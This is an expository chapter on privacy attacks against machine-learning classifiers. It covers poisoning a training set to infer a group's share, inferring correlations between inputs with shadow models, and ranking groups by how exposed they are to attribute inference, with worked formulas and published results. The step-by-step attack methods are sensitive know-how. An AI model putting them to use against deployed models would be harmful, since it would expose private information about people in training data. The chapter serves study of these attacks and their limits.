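A dishonest contributor can create a useful correlation instead of relying on one already in the data. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) describes an attack in which the contributor adds false records of group members, all with the same label. The model learns to associate the group with that label, but the association is weaker when there are more genuine members to dilute the false ones.

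The set-up adds one move to Suri and Evans's game with two candidate shares. Before training, the attacker contributes a fixed fraction of the training set without having seen anyone else's records. After training, it has label-only access to the model.

Chase and colleagues define the property on a record's features, not on its label. The group can be women, or emails with a negative tone, but not women with high incomes if income is the label. This definition makes poisoning essential to their theory. When the features show who belongs to the group, the best possible prediction for a woman depends only on the mix of labels among women with the same features, so adding more women with that mix doesn't change it. An ideal classifier trained on honest data therefore makes the same predictions whatever the group's share, but poisoning changes the mix of labels by an amount that depends on the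 share.

Claim 12 in the paper gives that amount. Let t be the group's share of the honest records, a the fraction of the whole training set that the attacker contributes (the paper calls it p), and c the chance that a particular kind of group member has label 1 in honest data. The attacker draws its records at random from the group and labels them all 1. In the poisoned data, the chance becomes

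a / (a + t(1 − a)) + c · t(1 − a) / (a + t(1 − a))

The first fraction is the proportion of group members in the training set who are fake, all of whom have label 1. The second is the proportion who are real, and a fraction c of these have label 1.

In this example, the attacker contributes 100 of the 1,000 training records. To keep the counting simple, we assume every group member has c = 0.4.

| | Group share 30% | Group share 70% |
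|---|---|---|
| Genuine members | 270 | 630 |
| Genuine members with label 1 | 108 | 252 |
| False members, all with label 1 | 100 | 100 |
| All members in the training set | 370 | 730 |
| Chance of label 1 after poisoning | 56% | 48% |

A classifier that picks the more likely label would predict 1 for these members if the group share is 30% and 0 if it is 70%, so the attacker only has to query the label to tell the two shares apart. Trained only on honest data, the classifier would predict 0 in both cases.

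The attack makes the correlation between membership and label depend on the unknown group share. If 40% of non-members also have label 1, membership and label are uncorrelated in the honest data. After poisoning, the formula from the two-by-two table gives a correlation of about 0.16 if the group share is 30%, and about 0.07 if it is 70%. The attacker adds the same 100 records in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of genuine members.

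For these two shares and 10% poisoning, the only members useful to query are those whose chance of label 1 in the honest data is between about 31% and 42%. Below that range the classifier predicts 0 for both shares, and above it 1 for both. In their main theorem, Chase and colleagues show that the attack succeeds with high probability if enough members are well inside this range and the training algorithm gets close enough to the best possible classifier, on poisoned data as well as honest data. Unusually for a privacy attack, the danger increases as the model generalises better.

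### Putting the poisoning attack into practice

A real attacker doesn't know anyone's exact chance of label 1. Chase and colleagues therefore train a large group of models on auxiliary data and choose as queries the people whose predicted labels vary most across these models. They then train shadow models with the false records included, and fit a linear meta-classifier to the labels the shadow models return.

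They also adapt the poisoning to the data. If most group members already have label 1, the attacker labels the false records 0. If the group is large, the attacker instead adds false records of people outside it, since a false association is easier to establish when few genuine records contradict it. In their example, an attacker wants a spam filter to treat every email containing the word "security" as spam, and this is easiest if few genuine emails contain the word.

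They tested the attack on income classifiers for a large American census dataset from the mid-1990s and on spam filters for emails from the energy company Enron. The properties included a random yes-or-no feature that they had added to the data. With about 10% poisoning, the attack was more than 90% accurate for every property. This included the share of emails with a negative tone, which was either 5% or 10%, even though the classifier never received tone as a feature.

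For comparison on the census data, Chase and colleagues also ran the white-box attack of Ganju and colleagues, without poisoning and with 1,000 shadow models. The poisoning attack in the last column used 100.

| Group | Candidate shares | White-box attack, no poisoning | Label-only attack, no poisoning | Label-only attack with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature | 5% or 15% | 52% | 50% | 100% (5% poisoned) |
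| Women | 40% or 60% | 96% | 61% | 99% (3% poisoned) |
| Black people | 10% or 25% | 95% | 55% | 97% (5% poisoned) |

The result for the random feature is the most convincing. For sex and race, changing the group's share may also change the number of high earners, and this kind of clue inflated earlier white-box results. A random feature doesn't provide that clue, and the white-box attack failed on it, as expected. Claim 12 shows why 5% poisoning is enough. About 10% of people in this dataset have a high income. After poisoning, the average person with the random feature should have a 56% chance of a high income if the feature's share is 5%, and a 33% chance if it is 15%.

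Too much poisoning can make the attack less accurate. In the example with shares of 30% and 70%, raising the false records from 10% to 30% of the training set would raise the members' chances of label 1 to 75% and 63%, respectively. The classifier would then predict 1 in both cases, so its predictions would no longer distinguish the two shares. In the Enron experiments, accuracy began to fall at around 30% poisoning for the random feature and sooner for negative emails.

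Larger networks were harder to attack when data were scarce. With 1,000 training records, attack accuracy fell from 100% for a network with one hidden layer to 81% for one with five. With 10,000 records and more shadow models, accuracy against the five-layer network rose to 92%. This fits the theory, since a large network trained on little data tends to generalise poorly.

The false records leave a trace in the poisoned models, which assign label 1 more often and so find more of the true cases but also raise more false alarms. Chase and colleagues accept that someone who inspected the training data might notice the attack. In secure multi-party computation, however, no one inspects the pooled records, and the cryptography can't guarantee that a party's records are true. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee that the group share stays hidden either.

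### Reading confidence scores with fewer shadow models

A label changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, so an attacker who sees only labels may need a lot of poisoning. Confidence scores reveal smaller effects. Suppose women in sales make up either 1% or 3.5% of the honest records, and the attacker poisons 0.4% of the training set. By Claim 12, if a saleswoman has a 10% chance of a high income based on the honest records, the model should predict 36% when the share is 1% and 19% when it is 3.5%. The predicted label is "low income" in both cases, but the scores are easy to tell apart.

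Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues (2022) built an attack that uses this difference in *SNAP*. They too define the property on features alone, and their attacker also knows the training algorithm and the size of the training set. The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker finds the more common label within the group, takes members who have it, and contributes them with the other label.
2. For each candidate share, it trains up to four shadow models with the false records included.
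3. It queries the shadow models with group members who have the more common label, and converts each confidence score y for the false label into a logit, log(y / (1 − y)). It fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to the logits for each candidate share and finds the cut-off that separates the two curves best.
4. It queries the real model in the same way. If most of the logits are above the cut-off, it chooses the smaller share, because the false records have more influence on a smaller group.

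In the example, the logits would be about −0.6 for the smaller share and −1.4 for the larger. Real logits vary from person to person, but Chaudhari and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that poisoning moves the two logit curves apart and makes them narrower. Four shadow models are enough because each supplies a logit for every group member the attacker queries. A meta-classifier treats each shadow model as a single training example, so it usually needs many more.

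In the Adult data, the attack distinguished a 1% share of women in sales from a 3.5% share with 96% accuracy at 0.4% poisoning. Larger groups needed about 5% poisoning for 90% accuracy, but an attacker can reduce this by poisoning only a subgroup. For example, to estimate the share of white men, the attacker can poison only white men who have never married. If this subgroup is a constant fraction of white men, its size rises and falls with theirs. Distinguishing a 15% share of white men from a 30% share then took 1% poisoning instead of 5%.

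Chaudhari and colleagues compared SNAP with the attack of Chase and colleagues on the census data, where women made up either 30% or 50% of the records. With 3% poisoning, SNAP was right 91% of the time, compared with 57% for the older attack. SNAP took 14 seconds, while the older attack took 768.

SNAP is clearly faster, but its accuracy advantage is harder to judge. It used confidence scores, which the older attack does not use. The older attack's 57% also comes from a reimplementation, made with the original researchers' help, and is far below the 99% that Chase and colleagues reported for women at the same poisoning rate. They were distinguishing between shares of 40% and 60%, which are no further apart than the shares in the later test, so the difference between the two results remains unexplained. In a fairer comparison, where both attacks used only labels, SNAP scored 98% for women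 and the older attack 70%, at 4.5% poisoning. For the share of Black people, the scores were 100% and 97%. Even in this comparison, Chaudhari and colleagues had chosen the poisoning rates to suit SNAP.

### Estimating the share directly

Because SNAP needs so few shadow models, the attacker can test one share after another instead of starting with two candidates. The attacker first guesses 50%, trains two shadow models with that share, and compares their logits with the real model's. If at least 95% of the shadow logits fall within the range of the real ones, the search stops. Otherwise the attacker moves to the middle of the lower or upper half of the remaining range, depending on which way the logits differ, and repeats the test. Chaudhari and colleagues allowed up to six rounds, so the search used at most twelve shadow models, compared with thousands for earlier methods.

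The table gives their average estimates over five trials, first without poisoning and then with 1% or 5% of the training set poisoned.

| Group | Dataset | True share | Estimate without poisoning | Estimate with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction workers | Census | 3.0% | 32.6% | 3.1% (1% poisoned) |
| Women in sales | Adult | 3.9% | 24.9% | 4.3% (1% poisoned) |
| Divorced men | Adult | 5.4% | 33.7% | 6.1% (1% poisoned) |
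| People with a bachelor's degree | Census | 10.0% | 58.3% | 10.4% (1% poisoned) |
| Black people | Census | 10.2% | 17.5% | 9.3% (5% poisoned) |
| Private-sector workers | Adult | 40.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% (5% poisoned) |
| White men | Adult | 43.0% | 31.5% | 45.0% (5% poisoned) |
| Women | Census | 52.1% | 30.3% | 50.0% (5% poisoned) |

The estimates for the smaller groups are impressive. The attacker started from a guess of 50% and ended within a percentage point of the truth. Without poisoning, Suri and Evans were typically off by 23 points when estimating the share of women in their census data. The results for large groups are weaker evidence, because the first guess was already close. For private-sector workers, the estimate was exactly 50% at 0%, 1% and 3% poisoning, which suggests that the search kept stopping at its starting point. For white men, the estimate was 26% at 1% poisoning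 and 50% at 3%, so an attacker who didn't know the truth would have had little basis for choosing between them.

Chaudhari and colleagues report a precision of 0.1 percentage points. A single run can't reach that, because six rounds of halving narrow the range from 100 points to only about 1.6. An average over several runs can look more precise than any one run.

### Testing whether a group is present at all

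When a group is very small, the main question is whether the training data contain any of its members. This is hard to tell without poisoning, because a handful of people barely affect a model trained on thousands. SNAP's accuracy on such tests was between 29% and 62% when the attacker added no records.

Poisoning makes a group's absence easy to notice. If the data contain no genuine members, the model's only records of the group are the false ones. In Claim 12, t is then zero and the chance of the false label is 100%, however few records the attacker adds. If the data instead contain ten genuine members, three of whom have that label, adding eight false records makes the chance 11 in 18, or 61%. A real model also uses what it has learned about similar people, so the difference will be smaller, but it can still be large enough to detect.

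With eight false records, Chaudhari and colleagues could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether each of three small groups was present in the training data. The groups were people born in Germany (0.1% of the data when present), people in protective services (0.05%, or ten people in a training set of 20,000), and people of Cuban origin (0.2%).

Such a test comes close to membership inference. If an attacker knows that only one employee of a hospital could belong to a certain group, detecting that group in a model trained on staff records reveals that the employee's record was included. Unlike ordinary membership inference, the attack doesn't require the person's full record, but the attacker needs other examples of the group to create the false records and query the model. These may be hard to find when the group is very rare.

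## Inferring correlations between input attributes

Suppose a bank releases a classifier that uses customers' age and income to predict whether their savings are above average. Creţu and colleagues developed an attack that infers from such a classifier whether older customers tend to have higher incomes. They posted a first version of their paper in 2021 and published the final one in *Science Advances* in 2024.

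The attacker wants the Pearson correlation between two inputs, X1 and X2, which here are age and income. The outcome Y is the amount of savings, and the classifier predicts whether Y is above a threshold. All the variables are numeric. The attacker infers which of three equal bins the correlation falls into: negative (−1 to −1/3), low (−1/3 to 1/3) or positive (1/3 to 1). A random guess is right a third of the time. The bins are wide, so a correct answer of "positive" doesn't distinguish a correlation of 0.35 from one of 0.95. Some of the tests used five bins, each 0.4 wide.

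The attacker has no real records but knows how each variable is distributed and, by default, how strongly each input correlates with the outcome. For a yes-or-no attribute, the distribution gives the group share, so the attacker already knows what a group-share attack tries to infer. Creţu and colleagues consider it realistic to assume the attacker knows the distributions, because organisations often publish them in research papers or to comply with regulations.

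### What the attacker can infer without the model

The known correlations already limit the unknown one. If age and income both rise closely with savings, they must also rise with each other.

The limits follow from a geometric picture, in which each variable is an arrow and the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Let a be the angle between X1 and Y, and b the angle between X2 and Y. The angle between X1 and X2 can't be larger than a + b or smaller than the difference between a and b. The correlation between X1 and X2 therefore lies between

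cos(a + b) and cos(a − b)

In terms of the known correlations r1 and r2, these limits are r1·r2 ± √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²)).

If age and income each have a correlation of 0.9 with savings, both angles are about 26°. The arrows for age and income are then at most 52° apart, so the correlation between them is between 0.62 and 1. The attacker can answer "positive" with certainty. The next table gives this case and five others. The last column assumes that every value in the range is equally likely.

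| Correlation of X1 with Y | Correlation of X2 with Y | Possible correlation of X1 with X2 | Best guess | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 to 1 | Positive | 100% |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −1 to −0.62 | Negative | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0 | −0.31 to 0.31 | Low | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 to 1 | Positive | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | Low or positive | 44% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.98 to 1 | Low or positive | 34% |

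The attack without a model picks the bin that the range covers most completely, and chooses at random if it covers several bins in full. Creţu and colleagues found that it was right 56.0% of the time, averaged over all possible pairs of known correlations. An attack on the model has to beat this baseline, since any lower accuracy could come from the attacker's prior knowledge alone. The attack without a model could also be used on its own if a research paper published the correlations with the outcome but not the model.

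### Why the model's answers reveal more

Suppose age, income and savings are normally distributed, and age and income each have a correlation of 0.5 with savings. The correlation between age and income could then be anything from −0.5 to 1. The attacker asks the classifier about a customer who is one standard deviation above average in both age and income. If age and income are uncorrelated, they are separate pieces of evidence for high savings, and an ideal classifier would give the customer a 92% chance of above-average savings. If their correlation is 0.8, a high income adds little evidence beyond the customer's age, and the chance is only 74%. A single confidence score can therefore rule out many of the possible correlations.

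This leak can occur even without flaws in training. Chase and colleagues reasoned that an ideal classifier trained on honest data makes the same predictions whatever a group's share, provided that its inputs show who belongs to the group. That reasoning doesn't apply to correlations between inputs. If the correlation between age and income changes while each input's correlation with savings stays fixed, the same customer's chance of high savings changes, and an accurate classifier has to reflect that. Creţu and colleagues leave open whether models have to leak these correlations in order to learn, but they do have to in this example.

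### Shadow models trained on synthetic records

To interpret the model's answers, the attacker needs shadow models trained on datasets that match the statistics he already knows but have many different correlations between age and income. For each dataset, he builds a correlation matrix, a table that gives the correlation between every pair of variables. He fills in the known correlations and chooses the others at random. He then generates synthetic records with these correlations and with the known distribution of each variable. As in the usual shadow-model method, he trains each shadow model with the real model's type and training settings, then sends it a batch of synthetic queries, usually 100. The meta-classifier infers the correlation's bin from the confidence scores.

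In their preprint, Creţu and colleagues report training 5,000 shadow models to attack a model with up to five variables, including the outcome, and 10,000 to attack one with six to ten.

The first step is hard because many random tables of correlations are impossible. For example, three variables cannot have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0. In *Generating Correlation Matrices Based on the Boundaries of Their Coefficients*, Numpacharoen and Atsawarungruangkit (2012) generated a million tables of random numbers between −1 and 1 for each number of variables. About 62% of the tables were possible for three variables, 18% for four and 0.001% for seven. They found no possible tables for eight or more variables.

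They solve this by filling in the table one correlation at a time. For each entry, they calculate the range that the earlier choices allow, which generalises the cos(a + b) and cos(a − b) limits, and draw a number from it. The first column has no such restrictions, so Creţu and colleagues put the outcome first and fill this column with the correlations the attacker already knows. They draw the correlation between X1 and X2 next, before other draws can narrow its range. Correlations drawn later tend to fall near the middle of their ranges, so the researchers also shuffle the order of the remaining variables each time.

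For the second step, Creţu and colleagues use a Gaussian copula, a method for generating variables with chosen distributions and chosen links between them. It draws a set of normally distributed numbers with the correlations in the table, then replaces each number with the value at the same percentile of the variable's real distribution. A number at the 84th percentile for income becomes the income that 84% of customers fall below. This replacement can change the correlations, so they generate 100 trial datasets, measure how far the correlations with the outcome in those datasets are from the known values, adjust the table by half the difference, and repeat up to ten times.

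An attacker who knows the distributions only roughly can still use the method. In a test on data about football players, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 82.9% when the attacker knew how many values fell into each of five intervals rather than each of 100. The main risk is that the synthetic records are unrealistic, since a Gaussian copula reproduces pairwise correlations but not, for example, a link between age and savings that reverses after retirement.

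### Results on synthetic data

For the simplest case, with two inputs and an outcome, Creţu and colleagues divided all possible pairs of known correlations into a grid of 40,000 cells. They generated 1,500 datasets of 1,000 records in each cell and trained a classifier on each dataset. The attack was right 95.6% of the time on average against logistic regression and 82.3% against small neural networks, compared with 56.0% without a model.

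The attack on logistic regression was at least 90% accurate except in a region around the point where neither input correlates with the outcome. At that point its accuracy was 47.2%, which is still better than a random guess. An ideal classifier would reveal nothing there, because it would give everyone a 50% chance whatever the correlation between the inputs. But Creţu and colleagues explain that a model making random predictions can still depend on its training data. Any sample of 1,000 records contains accidental patterns, and their form depends on how the inputs are related. For instance, if age and income are closely correlated, the small weights the classifier accidentally gives them will tend to have opposite signs.

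The neural networks leaked less than the logistic regressions, even though they had 292 weights and the logistic regressions only three. This is probably because training a neural network from a different random starting point can lead to a different network, which makes shadow models a less reliable guide to the real one. An attacker with white-box access faces the same problem. When Creţu and colleagues gave the meta-classifier the networks' weights instead of their answers, it was right only 55.0% of the time, no better than an attack without access to the model. Sorting the neurons into a standard order, as Ganju and colleagues had tried, raised this to 65.5%. For logistic regression, the weights worked as well as the confidence scores.

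However, the neural networks' weights do contain the information. A number called the seed determines their random starting point. When the attacker knew the seed and used it for every shadow model, the white-box attack reached 94.5% accuracy on three variables. On ten variables it reached 78.3%, about 30 points better than without a model. The black-box attack gained at most 4.6 points. Creţu and colleagues think most attackers won't know the seed, but someone who releases a model's parameters has a good reason to keep the seed secret.

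The attack becomes much less accurate as the number of variables grows, as the next table shows for logistic regression. In this experiment the correlation to be inferred was equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and the attack without a model was right about 49% of the time.

| Variables, including the outcome | Unknown correlations between inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 96.1% |
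| 4 | 3 | 84.9% |
| 5 | 6 | 78.4% |
| 6 | 10 | 70.4% |
| 10 | 36 | 58.2% |

With ten variables, access to the model raises the attacker's accuracy by only nine percentage points. The attacker has to allow for 35 other unknown correlations, each of which can affect the model's output, and any two inputs have less influence on the prediction. The attack is more accurate when the pair includes a strong predictor of the outcome. With six variables, accuracy was 90.6% when at least one of the two inputs had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the outcome, and 62.7% when neither had a correlation above 0.2.

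Knowing less about the other variables reduced the attacker's accuracy only modestly. When he knew only how X1 and X2 correlated with the outcome, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.4% for six variables and from 58.2% to 55.5% for ten. An attacker who knew every correlation except the one he wanted was right 99.9% of the time with ten variables, but the known correlations then restricted the missing one so tightly that the model no longer gave him an advantage.

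### Results on real data

Creţu and colleagues also attacked models trained on three real datasets. Fifa19 describes football players, and the models predicted whether a player's market value was above the median. Communities and Crime describes American communities, and the models predicted whether a community had any murders. Musk describes the shapes of molecules, and the models predicted whether a molecule was a musk. For each dataset, the researchers picked 100 random sets of three inputs and repeated this ten times.

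| Dataset | Bins | Without a model | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifa19 | 3 | 60.2% | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| Communities and Crime | 3 | 73.6% | 86.0% | 75.6% |
| Musk | 3 | 67.8% | 82.0% | 56.3% |
| Fifa19 | 5 | 29.4% | 79.1% | 61.2% |
| Communities and Crime | 5 | 27.6% | 70.6% | 56.0% |
| Musk | 5 | 28.7% | 72.0% | 41.7% |

With three bins, the attack on neural networks was less accurate than the attack without a model on the Musk data, and only two points more accurate on Communities and Crime. Creţu and colleagues call this baseline's high accuracy artificial. Most correlations in real data, including those with the outcome, are close to zero. When the correlations with the outcome are close to zero, the possible values for the correlation between two inputs run from nearly −1 to nearly 1, a range that covers only the "low" bin in full. The attack without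 a model therefore predicts "low" almost every time, and is usually right.

They added the tests with five bins to remove this advantage, but those tests may make the baseline too weak. A range from −0.99 to 0.99 fully covers the three middle bins, so the attack without a model now picks one of the three at random. A sensible attacker would always choose the central bin, from −0.2 to 0.2, because real correlations are usually small. The 67.8% for Musk suggests that about two thirds of its correlations lie between −1/3 and 1/3. Even if they were spread evenly over that interval, about 41% of all the correlations would be in the central bin. The 41.7% accuracy against neural networks may therefore be no better than always choosing that bin. The results for logistic regression are far above any such baseline.

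The small number of inputs is a more serious limitation. Fifa19 has 53 usable inputs, and Communities and Crime has 101, but each model received only three. The steep decline on synthetic data suggests that the attack would reveal much less about a model that used all the usable inputs.

### Fewer queries and less precise answers

A company that offers its model online can limit the number of queries or return less precise answers, but neither measure stopped the attack. Against logistic regression, five queries were enough for almost full accuracy with three variables, while four variables required 50 queries and five required 100. A single query gave 79.1% accuracy for three variables and 59.0% for five, compared with 49.6% without a model.

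Returning only the predicted label reduced the attack's accuracy from 96.0% to 90.8% for three variables, and from 78.4% to 71.9% for five. Results were similar for neural networks. Differential privacy helped only when it made the models useless.

Labels alone are informative because the correlation between two inputs affects how much the classifier relies on each. Suppose age has a correlation of 0.6 with savings, and income has one of 0.3. If age and income are uncorrelated, an ideal classifier gives income half as much weight as age. If their correlation is 0.5, it gives income no weight, because income is then linked to savings only through age. The attacker can distinguish these cases by checking whether changing only the income ever changes the predicted label.

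### Estimating correlations with the outcome

An attacker who doesn't know how each input correlates with the outcome can estimate these correlations from the labels the model gives to about 100 independently drawn records. In the preprint's test on Fifa19, the squared error was 0.073, compared with 0.489 for a random guess.

Because the attacker draws the inputs independently, he measures how the model responds to each input, which can differ from the correlation in the training data. For example, the classifier that ignores income, because income is linked to savings only through age, predicts above-average savings for anyone of above-average age. In the attacker's queries, income would not correlate with the predicted label, although its correlation with savings in the data is 0.3. Age would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the predicted label, compared with 0.6 in the data, because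 the predictions depend only on age while real savings also vary for other reasons.

More realistic queries would help, but to create them the attacker would have to know how age and income are correlated. He is trying to infer that correlation, and he needs each attribute's correlation with the outcome to do so. The accuracies in the previous sections come from attackers who knew the relevant correlations exactly. An attacker who had to estimate them from the model should expect lower accuracy, especially when the inputs are strongly correlated.

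### Using correlations to guess individuals' attributes

Creţu and colleagues also used the inferred correlations for attribute inference. The attacker knows everything about a person in the training data except one sensitive attribute.

1. He runs the correlation attack on every pair of inputs.
2. He generates synthetic datasets, keeps those whose correlations fall in the inferred bins, and merges them.
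3. He searches the merged data for records with the same label as the person and similar values for the known attributes, and widens the search until he finds at least one.
4. His guess is the average value of the sensitive attribute in the matching records.

They tested this on 1,000 logistic regression models, each trained on three random attributes from Fifa19, and attacked 500 players per model. The attacker had to say whether a player was in the bottom, middle or top third for the sensitive attribute, and was right 49.7% of the time (49.8% in the preprint). The two best earlier methods, by Mehnaz and colleagues and by Jayaraman and Evans, both reached 46.5%. Mehnaz and colleagues' attacker tries different values of the sensitive attribute and, if several produce the correct label, chooses the one that makes the model most confident.

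The improvement of about three points is statistically clear but small. Part of it comes from the exact correlation between each input and the outcome, which the new attack is given and Mehnaz and colleagues' method doesn't use. Jayaraman and Evans designed their method for an attacker with auxiliary data, but here it had none. A more informative comparison is with an attacker who never queries the model and uses only the player's label and the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the outcome. That attacker was right 41.7% of the time, so the correlations inferred from the model added eight points.

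Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that property inference poses no significant privacy risk, because it reveals general facts and not the attributes of a particular person. The attack of Creţu and colleagues shows that general facts can improve guesses about particular people. But Domingo-Ferrer counts an attribute as disclosed only if the attacker can determine it with great precision, and guesses that are right about half the time with three options fall far short of that.

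The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of EU data protection law, cites Creţu and colleagues among eleven works on inferring information from models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). According to the opinion, developers can call a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in its training set is insignificant, and such data may include inaccurate statistical inferences. This attack may not extract anything about those people in particular, because it would make the same guess about any player with the same label and known attributes, including one whose record was never in the training data.

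## Ranking groups by the correlation between a sensitive attribute and the label

Marriage may be more closely linked to a high income in some states than in others. Someone who uses an income classifier to guess people's marital status will guess most accurately where the link is strongest, so he would like to know which states those are. Kabir and colleagues developed an attack that ranks groups by the correlation between a sensitive attribute and the label. The default attacker of Creţu and colleagues knows this correlation from the start.

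The attacker needs only black-box access with confidence scores, and no auxiliary data or shadow models. But he has to know each person's label and every attribute except the sensitive one. He also knows which values the sensitive attribute can take, but not how common they are. He needs records for many people in each state, because he can rank the states only by querying the model about those people.

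The attack changes the sensitive attribute and observes the confidence score, so the attribute must be one of the model's inputs. A bank that leaves marital status out of its classifier is therefore safe from this attack, although Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can still infer the group share of an attribute that was left out.

### Two attacks that guess one person's attribute

The ranking builds on two attribute inference attacks introduced in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022). The first is the confidence score-based model inversion attack, or CSMIA. Suppose the attacker knows that Maria has a high income. He sends the model her record twice, once with "married" filled in and once with "single".

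- If the model predicts a high income for only one version, he guesses the marital status in that version.
- If it predicts a high income for both, he picks the version with the higher confidence score.
- If it predicts a low income for both, he picks the version with the lower confidence score, where the model is less sure of its mistake.

With only two labels, all three rules choose the marital status that makes the true label more probable. If the model has learned that being married raises everyone's chance of a high income, CSMIA will guess that every high earner is married and every low earner is single, whatever else is in their records.

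The label-only model inversion attack, or LOMIA, doesn't need confidence scores. The attacker collects the records for which only one marital status makes the model predict the correct label, and assumes that status is true. He then trains his own classifier on these records to infer marital status from the label and the other attributes, and applies it to everyone. He must know the labels of the whole training set to do this. Against a neural network trained on the Adult data, he could collect 9,960 of the 35,222 records, and the assumed status was right for 75% of them. Mehnaz and colleagues observe that the attacker's classifier depends heavily on the label and much less on the other attributes, so LOMIA's guesses also tend to be that high earners are married and low earners are single.

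Mehnaz and colleagues explained CSMIA's success differently. They expected a model to be more confident about the true version of a record because it had seen that version in training. Later evidence suggests that memorization contributes little. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) found that the risk was the same for people outside the training set as for people in it.

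In a 2026 follow-up, *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?*, Kabir, Sultana and colleagues tested the role of similar people directly. They picked 100 people from the census data. For each one, they altered the most similar records so that half were married and half single, and trained a new model. CSMIA then guessed 51 of the 100 correctly and LOMIA 49, no better than chance, which shows that the attacks had been exploiting what the model learned from similar people.

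### Why accuracy rises with the label correlation

The simplest version of this guess, "married" for every high earner and "single" for every low earner, needs no model at all. In a group where half the people are married and half have high incomes, this label rule is right for a fraction

(1 + c) / 2

of the people, where c is the size of the label correlation. For a correlation of 0.6, as in Table B, that is 80%.

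The next table compares the label rule with the two attacks. The first three rows come from the 2025 experiments and the last two from the follow-up. The label rule's accuracy in the first two rows assumes groups of equal size. Only about a quarter of people in the Adult data have high incomes, so the rule's accuracy there is calculated from the full two-by-two table.

| Data | Size of label correlation | Label rule | CSMIA | LOMIA |
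|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 51 states | 0 to 0.50, average 0.25 | 62.5% | 62.6% | 61.2% |
| Texas hospitals, 10 groups | 0 to 0.45, average 0.225 | 61.3% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| Adult | 0.44 | 70.1% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Census, follow-up | 0.40 | 70.0% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| Texas hospitals, follow-up | 0.40 | 70.0% | 68.6% | 70.4% |

LOMIA is within about 1.3 points of the label rule in every row. CSMIA is equally close in the first three rows but falls short of the rule in the other two. Neither attack gains much from the other attributes.

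The link between correlation and accuracy is therefore mostly arithmetic, and the experiments of Kabir and colleagues are consistent with this. Besides testing whole census training sets, they ran nine tests in which they raised the correlation among women and lowered it among men. Both attacks became more accurate for women and less accurate for men. On the Texas hospital data, where the sensitive attribute is sex and the label is whether a patient had one of the ten most common operations, accuracy rose as the correlation increased from 0.3 to 0.9.

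These tests suggest why attribute inference works much better on some groups than on others, a difference Mehnaz and colleagues had already noticed. Dibbo, Chung and Mehnaz (2023) studied this difference at length in *Model Inversion Attack with Least Information and an In-depth Analysis* but, according to Kabir and colleagues, found no consistent cause.

Most people could guess without a model that high earners are more often married. But an attacker can use a model to learn the direction of a less obvious correlation, such as the one between sex and common operations, and to find the groups where a correlation is strongest.

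### From confidence scores to an angle

To compare groups, Kabir and colleagues compute what they call the angular difference. For one state, the attacker proceeds as follows.

1. He queries the model about each person in the state twice, once as married and once as single.
2. He keeps only the people whose label the model predicts correctly both times.
3. He plots each of them as a point, with the confidence score for the single version on the horizontal axis and the score for the married version on the vertical axis.
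4. He fits one regression line to the high earners' points and another to the low earners', and measures the angle between the two lines.

If the sensitive attribute has more than two values, the points and lines lie in a space with one dimension per value. If there are more than two labels, the attacker averages the angles between all pairs of lines.

A simplified example shows why a stronger correlation widens the angle. Suppose half of a state's people are married, half have high incomes, and the correlation is 0.2. Then 60% of married people and 40% of single people have high incomes, so being married multiplies the odds of a high income by 2.25. Suppose the model applies this factor to everyone. A high earner who gets a 50% chance of a high income when listed as single will get 69% when listed as married, while an obvious high earner will get nearly 100% either way. The high earners'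 line therefore runs from (50, 69) to (100, 100), at about 32° to the horizontal axis. The pattern is reversed for low earners, because the model gives a low income a higher probability when they are listed as single. Their line runs from (69, 50) to (100, 100), at about 58°.

| Label correlation | Factor by which marriage multiplies the odds | Borderline high earner, as single and as married | Angle between the lines |
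|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% and 50% | 0° |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 50% and 69% | 27° |
| 0.5 | 9 | 50% and 90% | 67° |

The attacker fits lines instead of comparing average confidence scores, which would be simpler, because most people in both income brackets get scores between 95% and 100% whichever marital status the attacker fills in. These high scores dominate the average, whereas the slope of a line depends more on borderline people, who are the informative ones. The many high scores still tilt the fitted lines somewhat, so real angles differ from those in the example.

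### Ranking 51 states and 10 groups of patients

To test the ranking, Kabir and colleagues sampled census records from the 50 American states and the District of Columbia so that the label correlation was 0 in the first, −0.01 in the second, and so on down to −0.50. Where the data allowed, each contributed 1,000 people, half of them married. The attacker ranked the 51 groups from the largest angle to the smallest, and the researchers compared this order with the actual accuracy of CSMIA and LOMIA in each group.

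The two rankings matched closely, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.88 for CSMIA and 0.91 for LOMIA. This measure is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

For comparison, Kabir and colleagues tested an attacker who ran CSMIA on auxiliary data and ranked the states by the attack's accuracy on those data. The rank correlations were −0.12 and −0.13, so the ranking was useless. The attacker could not have succeeded, because the auxiliary records came from the original census, while the correlations in the training data depended only on the numbers that Kabir and colleagues had assigned to the states. A real attacker with census data might know quite well where marriage and income are most closely linked.

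On the Texas data, Kabir and colleagues divided patients into ten groups by their recorded status, with correlations from 0 to 0.45. The attack ranked the groups in almost exactly the reverse order, with the safest patients at the top, giving rank correlations of −0.93 for CSMIA and −0.92 for LOMIA.

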